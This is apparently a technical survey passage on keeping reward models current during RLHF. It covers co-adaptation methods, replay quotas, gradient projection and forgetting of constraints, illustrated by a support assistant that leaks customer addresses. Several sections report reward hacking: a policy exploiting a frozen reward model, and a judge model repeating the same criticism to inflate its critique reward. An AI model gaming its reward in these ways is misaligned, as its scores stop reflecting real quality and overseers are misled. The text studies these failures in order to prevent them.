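At each step, the policy writes 16 responses to each question, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. The method then picks a response from each group that the checking program accepts, and an assistant model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. If the program rejects the rewritten version, the two responses form a preference pair. If not, the assistant tries again. The reward model then trains on the new pairs, skipping any question without a valid pair.

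The program doesn't supply the rewards directly because it can read answers only in certain formats. In a test on about 1,100 responses, 96% of those it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. Rejection is therefore a less reliable label than acceptance, since 28% of the rejected responses were correct. Fewer of the rewritten answers should be mislabelled, because the assistant writes them to be wrong.

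Hong and colleagues tested this on two small policies and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of rewards | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model, frozen | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model, updated at each step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper lists 38.91% for the frozen model with Qwen, but the five scores beside it average 29.17%.) Updating the reward model prevented a collapse, but it scored only half a point higher than using the checking program alone.

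Hong and colleagues also measured the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark throughout training. It stayed around 89.7%, varying by less than half a point, which is good evidence that constant updating need not ruin a reward model. However, the frozen model had almost the same accuracy, 89.4%, and the Qwen policy was exploiting it by about step 120. The policy's rewards rose towards the maximum while its test accuracy fell. Benchmark accuracy therefore did not show which reward model the policy could exploit.

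The support company could make pairs the same way. Using its customer database, a program can search a response for other customers' addresses. The company could take a safe response, have another model insert such an address, confirm the leak with the search, and train the reward model to prefer the original. This would supply privacy pairs at every step, even after the assistant had stopped leaking, and so break the cycle of violations. Leaks that the search can't recognise, such as a description of where someone lives, would still go unlabelled.

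### Labels from the policy's own progress

For most preferences, no program exists to check which response is better. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* gets labels for the reward model by assuming that training improves the policy. The reward model ranks the policy's responses, and DPO trains the policy on those rankings. The old and new policies then answer another set of prompts, and the new policy's answer is labelled as better. The reward model trains on these pairs, mixed with pairs it labelled for the first policy update.

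The assumption fails wherever the policy gets worse, so the method has two safeguards. First, training saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, and the old reward model compares each checkpoint's answers with the old policy's on 2,000 fixed prompts. The checkpoint with the highest win rate becomes the new policy, but if it wins less than 60% of the comparisons, training stops and the old policy stays. Second, a filter drops any new pair in which the old reward model scores the new policy's answer below the old policy's by more than one standard deviation of that model's scores.

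The researchers tested the 60% threshold by running four consecutive policy updates. They checked the reward model's evaluations against AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 to compare a policy's answers with a reference model's and corrects for length.

| Policy update | Win rate over the previous policy, by the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
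| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

The reward model still preferred the fourth policy to the third, although GPT-4's rating had dropped by more than four points. A win-rate threshold of 50% would therefore have accepted the fourth policy. This is only one sequence of updates, though, and a high win rate can also be a warning sign. Meta capped its reward model's win rate at 65% after a bad release.

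Both safeguards depend on the old reward model being right. Suppose its scores have a standard deviation of 2, it scores refusals 1.5 points above leaks, and the new assistant has begun to leak. A pair containing a refusal and a leak passes the filter, and the reward model learns that the leak is better. The researchers deliberately keep such mildly disputed pairs because some reveal the old reward model's errors. When they kept only pairs on which it clearly agreed with the label, the new reward model did slightly better on a benchmark but the policy did worse.

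With this method, the policy won 54.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after two updates, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with a frozen reward model. The reward model's own results on RewardBench are more mixed.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| After first update | 98.3 | 63.9 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 85.8 |
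| After second update | 98.2 | 66.3 | 87.8 | 95.7 | 87.0 |

After the first update, the average score rose by 1.1 points even though safety fell by 2.7, because a large gain in reasoning outweighed the loss. The researchers think the policy was weaker outside reasoning and so produced poorer training pairs there. Safety returned to its old level after the second update. Since both updates started from the original reward model, this recovery suggests that the second set of pairs did less harm, but it doesn't show that a continuously updated model would relearn what it had lost.

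### Labels from the reward model itself

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method in which the reward model labels its own pairs but also receives new information from the policy. This information is the policy's hidden states, the numbers that its last layer computes as it processes the text. The reward model combines these with what it computes from the response to produce a score.

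At each step, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the scores are used to update the policy. R2M then takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preference pair, fetches the latest hidden states and trains the reward model on the pair. A second term in the loss favors sharper separation between the responses.

Using only the extremes should make the labels more reliable, since the reward model is less likely to be wrong about a wide gap than a narrow one. R2M also freezes the language model inside the reward model and trains only the scoring layer and the part that processes the hidden states. The influence of the hidden states increases gradually over the run.

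The reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, measured on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset that also supplied the training prompts. The comparisons below suggest that the hidden states matter more than the self-made labels. All use RLOO, and the AlpacaEval 2 column shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

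| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Summarisation win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Without the hidden states, self-labelling slightly improved results on dialogue but made them considerably worse on summarisation. Replacing R2M's hidden states with random noise lowered the dialogue result to 25.4%, below the frozen model's.

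R2M's policies also earned higher reward scores and moved further from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model had become harder to exploit, since quality improved as well. A change in the scale of the scores could explain part of this pattern, because training a reward model on its own rankings widens its score gaps and RLOO doesn't normalise them. But R2M helped just as much with GRPO, which does normalise them, raising the AlpacaEval 2 result from 29.5% to 35.6%, so scale is unlikely to be the main reason for the better results.

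### Updating the reward model first

In Cooper and R2M, the reward model scores each batch of responses for the policy to learn from, and only then trains on that batch. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order.

In this work, the policy is itself a judge that writes a critique of two responses and then picks the better one. Rewarding only correct picks is not enough, because existing judges wrote flawed critiques in 20 to 30% of the cases where they picked correctly. A second model, MetaRM, is therefore trained to score the critiques.

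People have written critiques for part of the training data. At each step, the judge writes new critiques for a batch of prompts. Where human critiques exist, GPT-5-mini measures how well the new ones match them, and MetaRM trains on the results. MetaRM then scores the critiques for the remaining prompts before the judge updates. MetaRM's score counts only as a bonus for a correct pick, so a persuasive critique earns nothing if the judge picks the wrong response.

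Wang and colleagues compared several versions by the judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| MetaRM | Qwen judge, 7 billion | Llama judge, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Trained once, then frozen | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Updated before each policy step | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Updated with twice the learning rate and two passes | 54.1% | not reported |
| Updated, but its score replaces the reward for correct picks | 55.8% | 61.4% |

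Regular updates improved on the frozen version by less than a point, and faster updates erased that gain, apparently because tracking the newest batch too closely does harm. The last row shows why the fixed reward for correct picks is worth keeping. Without it, the Qwen judge did slightly better, but the Llama judge's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 52.0% to 35.6%.

MetaRM's accuracy stayed high when it was trained alongside the judge but declined when it was frozen. However, updating MetaRM could not correct a fault in the labels. In long training runs, the judge learned to repeat the same criticism, and its reward for critiques rose while its picks got worse. The researchers addressed this by having GPT-5-mini check for repetition. They had tested GPT-5-mini's similarity measure on only 49 critiques, where it agreed with a person's verdict 86% of the time.

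### One-off, periodic and incremental updates

How often to update is the subject of an experiment at Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on preferences from a simulator, a larger reward model that stands in for people. They compare several schedules:

- **One-off:** collect all the choices using the initial policy, fit a reward model, then train the policy.
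- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 choices, fit a new reward model to everything collected so far and train a new policy, both from their original starting points. The new policy then supplies the next responses.
- **Incremental:** adjust the existing reward model and policy after every 64 choices.

A fourth version adds an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to the incremental schedule and uses it to choose which responses to compare.

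Periodic updating improves on the one-off schedule, and more so with shorter periods, but each period means training two models again. Incremental updating avoids that cost. However, earlier incremental algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal. When the policy trains on response $y$, paired with $y'$, the signal is

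$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

A positive signal makes $y$ more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm uses every pair in both orders. If the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.2 for $y$ and −0.2 for $y'$. With an illustrative nudge of $\epsilon=0.05$, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

The nudge may help because making a response less likely doesn't control which responses become more likely, and those may be worse. The alternatives, lowering the learning rate or returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse, both left the policy weaker.

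The algorithm also penalises the policy for moving away from a running average of its own past parameters, which discourages sudden jumps. The formula also limits the effect of a scale shift. An offset added to every score cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and without the nudge the signal cannot exceed 0.5, however far apart the scores are. If a gap doubles from 3 points to 6, the signal rises only from 0.45 to 0.50.

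With fewer than 20,000 choices, the version that also selects its own comparisons matched one-off training on 200,000. Several changes contributed to this gain, so incremental updating can't account for all of it. The paper's larger claim, a thousandfold reduction in data at a million choices, is an extrapolation. The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the finished policies, so any flaw in its preferences would not show in the results.

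The periodic schedule refits the reward model to all earlier choices, which helps it retain constraints in a way that a win rate doesn't measure. The incremental update uses only the latest 64 choices. If the support company used the incremental update, 2% of prompts invited a leak, and the assistant leaked on 0.06% of those, a pair with exactly one leak would turn up about once in 650 updates. Training on the thousands of other pairs in between could gradually erase the rule against leaks from the reward model.

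### Editing written criteria

When the reward model is a language model that applies written criteria, it can be updated by editing the text. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to make such edits while a policy trains on creative writing and role-play. The agent can change the criteria, how each one is converted to a number, and how the numbers are combined. For example, if a policy starts inventing statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower its total score, while a separate deduction for unsupported figures targets the fault directly.

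The agent reviews the scoring system every five training steps, using recent responses and a record of how they were scored. It looks for high scores on bad behaviour, new kinds of response that the criteria don't cover, and scores too close together to guide training. It changes the system only if the evidence points to a particular fault.

When the agent finds a fault in the current scoring system during a review, it drafts several alternatives, and each alternative scores the same recent responses as the current system. An alternative replaces the current system only if it corrects the fault, preserves the scores of unproblematic responses and still distinguishes between responses to the same prompt. Between reviews, the scoring system is fixed and the agent plays no part in the scoring.

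Li and colleagues compared EvoRS with four other methods. One kept EvoRS's initial scoring system unchanged, one used fixed criteria written for each prompt, and two adapted their criteria to the policy's responses. All three AI judges rated the policies trained with EvoRS highest, at 2.1 points above the starting policy in writing and 4.8 in role-play. EvoRS also reduced the rate of reward hacking and the share of responses that the criteria failed to cover.

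The check on unproblematic responses only partly tests whether old rules survive an edit, because it covers only recent responses. If the support company's assistant no longer leaks private data, every recent response gets full marks on the privacy criterion, and deleting that criterion would change no ranking in the comparison. The agent might even choose it for deletion, since a criterion that every response passes doesn't help separate them. The company could prevent this by adding old leaking answers to the responses that every alternative must score.

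One advantage of written criteria over learned weights is that a person can read an edit and notice that it removed the privacy criterion. A change in how the scores are combined is harder to spot, because the criterion may still be there but have too little weight to affect the overall score.

### Whether old constraints survived

The published results give little evidence about what a reward model forgets when it is updated during policy training. Cooper and R2M each report a single accuracy figure for the reward model, and MetaRM measures accuracy as agreement with the same measure used to train its reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* evaluates policies by their average win rate, and EvoRS evaluates them by benchmark quality and rates of reward failure. Mutual-Taught comes closest because it reports the reward model's accuracy by category, but its safety score pools many rules,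 so a reward model could forget one completely with little change in the score.

A direct test during training would require little extra computation. The incremental algorithm at Google DeepMind samples about 2,000 responses per update. If the support company kept 200 pairs of leaks and refusals as an anchor set and scored them after every tenth update, the reward model would have about 2% more responses to score.

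## Retraining on old and new data together

The simplest way to keep an old constraint in a reward model is to keep its preference pairs in the training data. Bai's and Meta's teams both did this, but neither reported a comparison without the old pairs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) made that comparison in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, running four retraining rounds and varying what each round inherited from the earlier ones.

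### The experiment

Wolf and colleagues replaced human annotators with a gold reward model, a large fixed scorer with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset, and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then used PPO to train the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.0001$).

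Every 300 steps, the researchers scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the reward model and the gold model. Comparing the two scores shows when the policy is overoptimising. They ran most set-ups with eight random seeds, and each run took about 35 hours on one GPU, plus 18 hours of gold scoring.

Every reward model started from the same base model rather than from an earlier reward model. The experiment therefore tests which data to keep, but it doesn't measure how quickly a reward model forgets when it is fine-tuned on new data.

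### Which data to keep

| Training data in round four | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than round one |
| Sample from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than latest only |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | Best |

Pooling outperformed the alternatives most clearly when the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was between 50 and 200 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Beyond about 200 nats, the gold scores of round-one policies collapsed below zero, while those of round-four policies stayed positive with all three kinds of data. The ranking of the three kinds of data had appeared by round two. Gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four in every variation the researchers tried.

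The pooled reward models were trained on four times as many pairs, which makes their lead hard to interpret. The sample from all rounds is a fairer test of old data because it differs from the latest-only set in age but not in size. Models trained on it did only slightly better than the latest-only models. (The latest-only runs also had four seeds instead of eight.) Most of the advantage of pooling therefore seems to come from the amount of data, which is also Wolf and colleagues' explanation. This is a good reason to keep old labels, but weak evidence that the old pairs contained information the new ones lacked.

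In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found old preference pairs more useful. They trained small groups of language models to cooperate on writing, coding, tool use and travel planning, and retrained the reward model each round on a sample from all rounds. A decay factor set how much the older pairs counted, from 0 (latest round only) to 1 (all rounds equally). The best factor for the reward model was above 0.5 on all four tasks, while for a version of DPO it was between 0 and 0.2 on most of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reward model needs a wide variety of examples, while DPO benefits more from a high density of good ones. But they collected only 20 pairs per round and judged the reward model by how well the policies performed.

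### Combining old and new reward models

A developer can also keep the old reward models instead of the old data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores from every round's model, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. At 70 million parameters, none of these clearly beat using the latest model alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a good deal and came close to pooling by round four. Both methods run every round's model on every response, so scoring in round six takes six times as much compute as using one model.

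The two rules would treat a lost constraint very differently. Suppose the support company's round-one model scores leaks three points below refusals, the next five models have lost the rule and score leaks half a point above, and refusals score zero in every version. The average leak score is

$$\frac{-3+5\times0.5}{6}=-0.08$$

so almost nothing remains of the penalty, and after one more such round the average is zero. The lowest score is still −3, and no later model can raise it. That protects the privacy rule, but it would equally preserve a mistake in the round-one model, or a rule that the company has since withdrawn.

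### Where the policy restarts

The policy's starting point mattered at least as much as the data. Restarting each round from the original checkpoint was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted from the original checkpoint, with reward models trained on the same kind of sample, improved every round. A better reward model was therefore not enough to repair a policy that an earlier one had damaged. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long training, which had made the policy's outputs less varied, so the new reward model had fewer alternatives to reward.

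Another variant started each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. Performance improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

Each time the support company restarts from its original assistant, it has to use the new reward model to teach the privacy rule from scratch, because the original assistant leaks private information.

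Wolf and colleagues also consider whether repeated retraining must eventually settle. They borrow the concept of performative stability. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the responses of a policy trained against it produces the same reward model. A theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a limited change in the responses. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition, because a small change in scores can greatly change which policy is best. The support company's cycle of violations is an example of retraining that never settles.

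### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Two reward models can give similar average scores and still disagree about the few very high-scoring responses, which influence policy training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of scores. They first rescaled each model's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $r$ and $r'$ are two independent scores from the reward model, and $s$ and $s'$ are two from the gold model, its square is

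$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(r,r')]+\mathbb{E}[k(s,s')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)],\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2\ell^2}$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for distant ones, and $\ell$ sets what counts as distant. If the distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Suppose the gold scores are +1 and −1 equally often, while the reward model gives a tenth of responses a score of 3 and the rest a score of −1/3. Both sets of scores have a mean of zero and a variance of one, but with $\ell=1$ the squared MMD is 0.28, because only the reward model's scores have a long upper tail.

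In every round, the discrepancy between the reward model and the gold model rose again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. It rose fastest in round one, so later reward models stayed close to the gold model for longer.

MMD would not help the support company find a lost constraint, because it does not account for which response received which score. If the gold model gives refusals +1 and leaks −1, the reward model does the reverse, and both kinds of response are equally common, then the two score distributions are identical. The MMD is zero even though the reward model scores leaks above refusals. MMD also cannot detect a uniform scale shift, because the rescaling removes it.

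### Limits of the experiment

The gold model stayed the same across all four rounds, so the pooled old and new labels followed the same standard. All the rounds also drew instructions from the same source. The results therefore don't cover cases where a company revises its rules or where its new data no longer include a topic.

Wolf and colleagues also didn't track individual constraints, so a reward model could have lost one rule completely while its policies' average gold score rose. Bhandari and colleagues tracked individual goals, but only in DPO policies. The smaller reward models also had a thousandth as many parameters as the model Meta started from. Larger models can probably hold more rules at once, and they gained more from combining versions, so the ranking of methods could change with size.

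### A fixed quota for each constraint

Pooling keeps every privacy pair but lets the pairs' share of the data shrink each round. A replay quota fixes the share instead. The developer decides that a fraction $q$ of the pairs in every batch must come from the constraint slice, so that the loss stays at

$$\mathcal{L}=q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{privacy}}+(1-q)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

however large the pool becomes. To keep the original 2%, the support company needs the following numbers of privacy pairs if each training pass reads as many pairs as the pool contains.

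| Round | Pairs in the pool | Privacy share without a quota | Privacy pairs needed for 2% | Readings of each original pair per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 2 |
| 6 | 600,000 | 0.33% | 12,000 | 6 |
| 12 | 1,200,000 | 0.17% | 24,000 | 12 |

By round six, the company must either find 10,000 more privacy pairs or train on each of the original 2,000 six times per pass. With batches of 128, the quota puts two or three privacy pairs in every batch. Multiplying the loss on each privacy pair by six would have the same effect on average, but 65% of batches would still contain no privacy pairs, and the others would change the model much more.

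Repeating pairs can cause overfitting. Wolf and colleagues trained their reward models for five passes, which in round six would mean training on each privacy pair 30 times. The model may then memorise the pairs instead of learning the rule. If most of the old refusals begin with the same apology, for example, it may learn to reward the apology and give a high score to an answer that apologises but still leaks private information. The company can check for this by keeping some privacy pairs out of training. If the loss keeps falling on the repeated pairs but rises on the held-out ones, it should make fewer passes or add new pairs.

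The other data in the batch may slow overfitting. Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, fine-tuned language models on a music dataset mixed with 0%, 10% or 20% general text, and the models given more general text overfitted more slowly. In the company's case, 98% of each batch is other data, but that won't stop a large model from memorising 2,000 short examples.

Each quota also leaves less of the batch for the others. Ten rules at 2% each take up a fifth of every batch, and 30 take up three-fifths. A company with many rules would have to give smaller quotas to rules the reward model learns easily, such as refusing a plainly dangerous request, and larger ones to rules with subtle violations.

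### Replay in language models and a world model

Direct tests of such quotas in language reward models are hard to find, but two studies from 2026 test replay in other models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. The model completely forgot each earlier task when trained without replay, but retained them all with it.

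Another experiment tested replay on ordinary text, using a model with 205 million parameters that was trained on general web pages and then fine-tuned on mathematics. Fine-tuning on mathematics alone improved the model's mathematics but damaged its general ability. Adding old text to the training objective prevented nearly all of the damage. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on the old text, measured by KL divergence, worked best, but continuing to train on that text worked almost as well.

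Replay failed when the model had no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 17,000 words or word fragments per parameter, mostly in English. Even with replay, it could then learn Spanish only by losing English. A model of the same kind with much less prior training learned Spanish without that loss. A reward model that starts from a large language model probably has the capacity for one more privacy rule, but most of these experiments used models with under 50 million parameters, and most added only one new task.

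The closest result to a retrained reward model comes from *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026). Nijjer trained an agent on four small grid puzzles in turn. The agent had a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, with a reward head that predicts reward. The world model kept training on a store of all past experience. A separate network, the actor, chose the moves.

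After the agent had trained on all four puzzles, Nijjer tested how well the reward head could still distinguish success from failure on one of the earlier puzzles. The measure was the gap between its average prediction at moments of real success and its average prediction at moments that earned nothing. Dividing this gap by the gap just after the agent had learned that puzzle gave retention ratios of 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 for the three seeds. The reward head had forgotten nothing measurable, although Nijjer had predicted in writing that it would forget some tasks.

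The actor did forget, and its average return on the same puzzle fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6. Further reinforcement learning inside the frozen world model failed to restore the skill in all three seeds, whereas imitating the best imagined attempts restored it in all three. Similarly, the support company's assistant can start leaking again even if its reward model still penalises leaks.

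These rewards came from the game rather than from people, and the puzzles look different from one another, so the puzzles may interfere with each other less than helpfulness and privacy do. Nijjer also trained agents without replay, and their performance on the first of two puzzles collapsed, but that test measured the agents' behaviour rather than the reward head's predictions.

### Growing cost

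Pooling makes each round take more compute than the one before. With one pass per round, the support company's reward models would process 2.1 million pairs over six rounds, compared with 600,000 if each round used only its own data.

The company can cut this by keeping all the constraint pairs and sampling the rest. In round six, it could train on 100,000 new pairs, 96,000 ordinary old pairs and 4,000 privacy examples, made by including each original privacy pair twice per pass instead of six times. The training set would be a third the size of the full pool, and privacy pairs would still make up 2% of it. The reward model would probably lose some general quality, since Wolf and colleagues got worse results with samples than with full pools.

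Old data can also help a model learn from new data. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) mixed general text into fine-tuning while keeping the total number of training steps the same. Some replay improved results on the new task in all three areas they tested. The gain was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much new data for instruction-following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Marek and colleagues found that replay also let them use a higher learning rate without much forgetting, so the model reached its target in less time.

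### Deleted and private data

A company may be unable to keep its old pairs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives privacy and efficiency as common reasons why old data are unavailable. The pairs the support company uses to teach the privacy rule contain real customers' addresses. If those customers ask for their data to be deleted, the company loses the examples it most needs.

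Marek and colleagues avoided storing data by having the old language model write its own replay text before training started, which worked as well as replaying real data. A reward model can't do this because it only produces scores. But the company can have another language model write conversations about invented customers, each with one response that reveals an invented address and one that declines, so the pairs contain no real person's data.

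Substitute data can also do harm. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write hardware code, they used another developer's training text in place of the original. Training on it directly made forgetting worse than using no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn a new kind of text. Using the same text only to keep the model's predictions steady nearly eliminated forgetting. The company should therefore make its invented conversations resemble real ones and check them on whatever real privacy pairs it may still keep.

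Substitutes for the old data also have to cover the old rule. A thousand extra conversations about billing, for example, would do little to preserve a rule about addresses. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* reports that a KL penalty computed on the new task's data did not prevent forgetting in models that process images and text, and made the new task harder to learn. It concludes from a theoretical analysis that the limit on how much the model changes should apply to data from the earlier tasks.

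### Labels that contradict a revised standard

Replay preserves old labels whether or not they are still right, so a replay quota can keep a withdrawn rule in force. Suppose 300 of the original privacy pairs favour refusing to tell a joint account holder about the other holder's order. The company now allows the disclosure and collects 300 new pairs that favour answering. If nothing else distinguishes the two sets, the best-fitting model predicts a 50% preference for each response. If the quota also repeats each old pair six times while each new pair appears once, training includes 1,800 readings of the old pairs and 300 of the new. The model then predicts an 86% preference for refusing and scores refusals 1.8 points higher than answers.

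One response is to give older labels less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair from time $t$ by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. They built this into DPO and simulated changing preferences by switching the reward model that supplied the labels, either suddenly or gradually. Their method did significantly better than ordinary DPO when preferences changed and about as well when they did not.

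Discounting by age suits a general change in taste, but it also weakens rules that haven't changed. With $\gamma=0.8$ and one time step per round, the support company's round-one pairs have a weight of 0.33 in round six. The unchanged privacy rule's share of the total weight falls from 0.33% to 0.18%.

Selective forgetting works better than uniform forgetting when only some preferences change. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, tested this with a small reward model that chose which of 21 language models' responses to show to each of 1,500 users. Partway through, they simulated a change in some users' preferences. When a user's rating was surprisingly far from the prediction, their method reduced the model's confidence only in the features behind that prediction. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discounted or discarded old data uniformly. A model that stopped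 learning did worse than choosing at random.

This method needs ratings that reveal the error, and a leak may not lead to any. The customer who receives someone else's address may be satisfied, and the person whose address it is never sees the conversation. The support company should instead select the outdated pairs by rule. If it stores the constraint and the guideline version with every pair, it can find the 300 pairs about joint accounts, have annotators relabel them, and leave the other 1,700 at full weight.

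Some old pairs will have no such record. The company could score them with a reward model trained only on recent labels and pick out the pairs where its scores strongly contradict the old label. An annotator should then relabel those pairs, since the model may have forgotten the privacy rule.

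## Retaining constraints by limiting how far the model may change

Replay protects a rule by training on its pairs again. A developer can instead limit how far an update moves the reward model from a version that enforced the rule. Five methods do this, and they differ in what the developer must keep and how well researchers have tested them.

| Method | What the update needs besides new pairs | Where researchers have tested retention |
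|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection | Old pairs | Image reward model |
| Distillation from the old version | Old examples and the old version's scores for them | Text classifiers |
| Weight interpolation | The old version's weights | Text classifiers |
| Low-rank adaptation | The old version's weights | Robot reward models |
| Separate frozen penalty model | The penalty model or written rule | Direct tests are hard to find |

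### Removing the part of a step that conflicts

A training step raises the loss on old pairs when the new gradient and the old one have a negative inner product. *HPSv3++* computes both gradients at every step, from one batch of new pairs and one batch of old ones. If the inner product is positive, training uses the new gradient unchanged. Otherwise it uses

$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{old}}$$

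The subtracted term is the part of the new gradient that lies along the old one. The remainder is perpendicular to the old gradient, so to a first approximation the step does not change the old loss.

The toy reward model from earlier has only two weights, $w_d$ for detail and $w_p$ for revealing another customer's data, so the projection is easy to work out. After round one the weights are $(1,-4)$, and a leaking answer scores −3 against 0 for a refusal. The loss on a privacy pair is $\log(1+e^{w_d+w_p})$, which gives

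$$g_{\text{old}}=\sigma(-3)\,(1,1)=(0.047,\;0.047)$$

In the new pairs, annotators choose the detailed answer 99% of the time, so

$$g_{\text{new}}=(\sigma(1)-0.99,\;0)=(-0.26,\;0)$$

The inner product is −0.012, a conflict, and the projection gives

$$g_{\text{proj}}=(-0.26,\;0)-(-0.13,\;-0.13)=(-0.13,\;0.13)$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so $w_d$ rises and $w_p$ falls by the same amount. The leaking answer's score, $w_d+w_p$, stays at −3. By the time $w_d$ reaches 4.6, $w_p$ is −7.6. Without the projection, $w_p$ stayed at −4 and the leaking answer ended up 0.6 points above the refusal. The projection slows training, because $w_d$ moves only half as far with each step.

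The toy model is a favourable case for the projection because its old gradient always points the same way. In a deep network the gradient's direction changes as the weights change, so the old loss can still rise. Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients of two goals were almost at right angles, in which case the projection changes each step very little. The projection would help if the forgetting they observed came from many small conflicts between the gradients, but not if it came from the curvature of the old loss, which the projection does not correct for.

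The method also protects only what the old batch represents. *HPSv3++* used two old pairs on each of eight GPUs, or 16 in total. If the support company drew 16 old pairs at random from a pool in which 2% concern privacy, 72% of its batches would contain no privacy pair. Even a batch with one could fail to protect the privacy rule, because a step that helps the other 15 pairs can have a positive inner product overall while damaging that rule. Computing a separate gradient for the privacy pairs and projecting against that would be safer, but it would require an extra forward and backward pass for each protected rule.

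One advantage of replay over projection is that it lowers the old loss by adding the old gradient to the update. Projection only avoids raising that loss, so a rule that has already weakened may stay weak. Projection also requires the old pairs (*HPSv3++* kept all 285,000), so a company that has had to delete them can't use it.

### What the accuracy results can and can't show

*HPSv3++* reports accuracy on the old benchmark and on two new test sets, one for aesthetic quality and one for how well an image follows its prompt.

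| Version | Old benchmark | New: aesthetic quality | New: prompt-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, original base model | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3, newer base model | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After training with projection | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After the second training stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

Training with projection lowered the score on the old benchmark by 1.1 points and raised scores on the new test sets by 7.5 and 12.4 points. Neither the main ablation table nor the appendix includes a run that fine-tuned the same model on the same new pairs without projection, so we can't tell from this experiment how much forgetting the projection prevented.

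Ordinary fine-tuning might also have caused little forgetting, because the researchers made a single pass over the new pairs at a low learning rate ($5\times10^{-7}$). They also used the old HPSv3 to filter the new labels, dropping a pair when both HPSv3 and a second AI judge disagreed with the human annotator. This removed some of the labels most likely to conflict with what the old model had learned.

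The gains are also less impressive compared with the original HPSv3 in the top row. It already scored 74.5% on aesthetic quality, so training with projection mostly recovered what the move to a newer base model had lost there. Prompt-following improved more convincingly, by 6.5 points over the original. The second stage raised all three figures, but it didn't use projection.

### Penalising changes in the old version's score gaps

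Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. To retain a constraint, the company can store some pairs, record how far apart the old version scored the two responses, and charge the new version for departing from those gaps:

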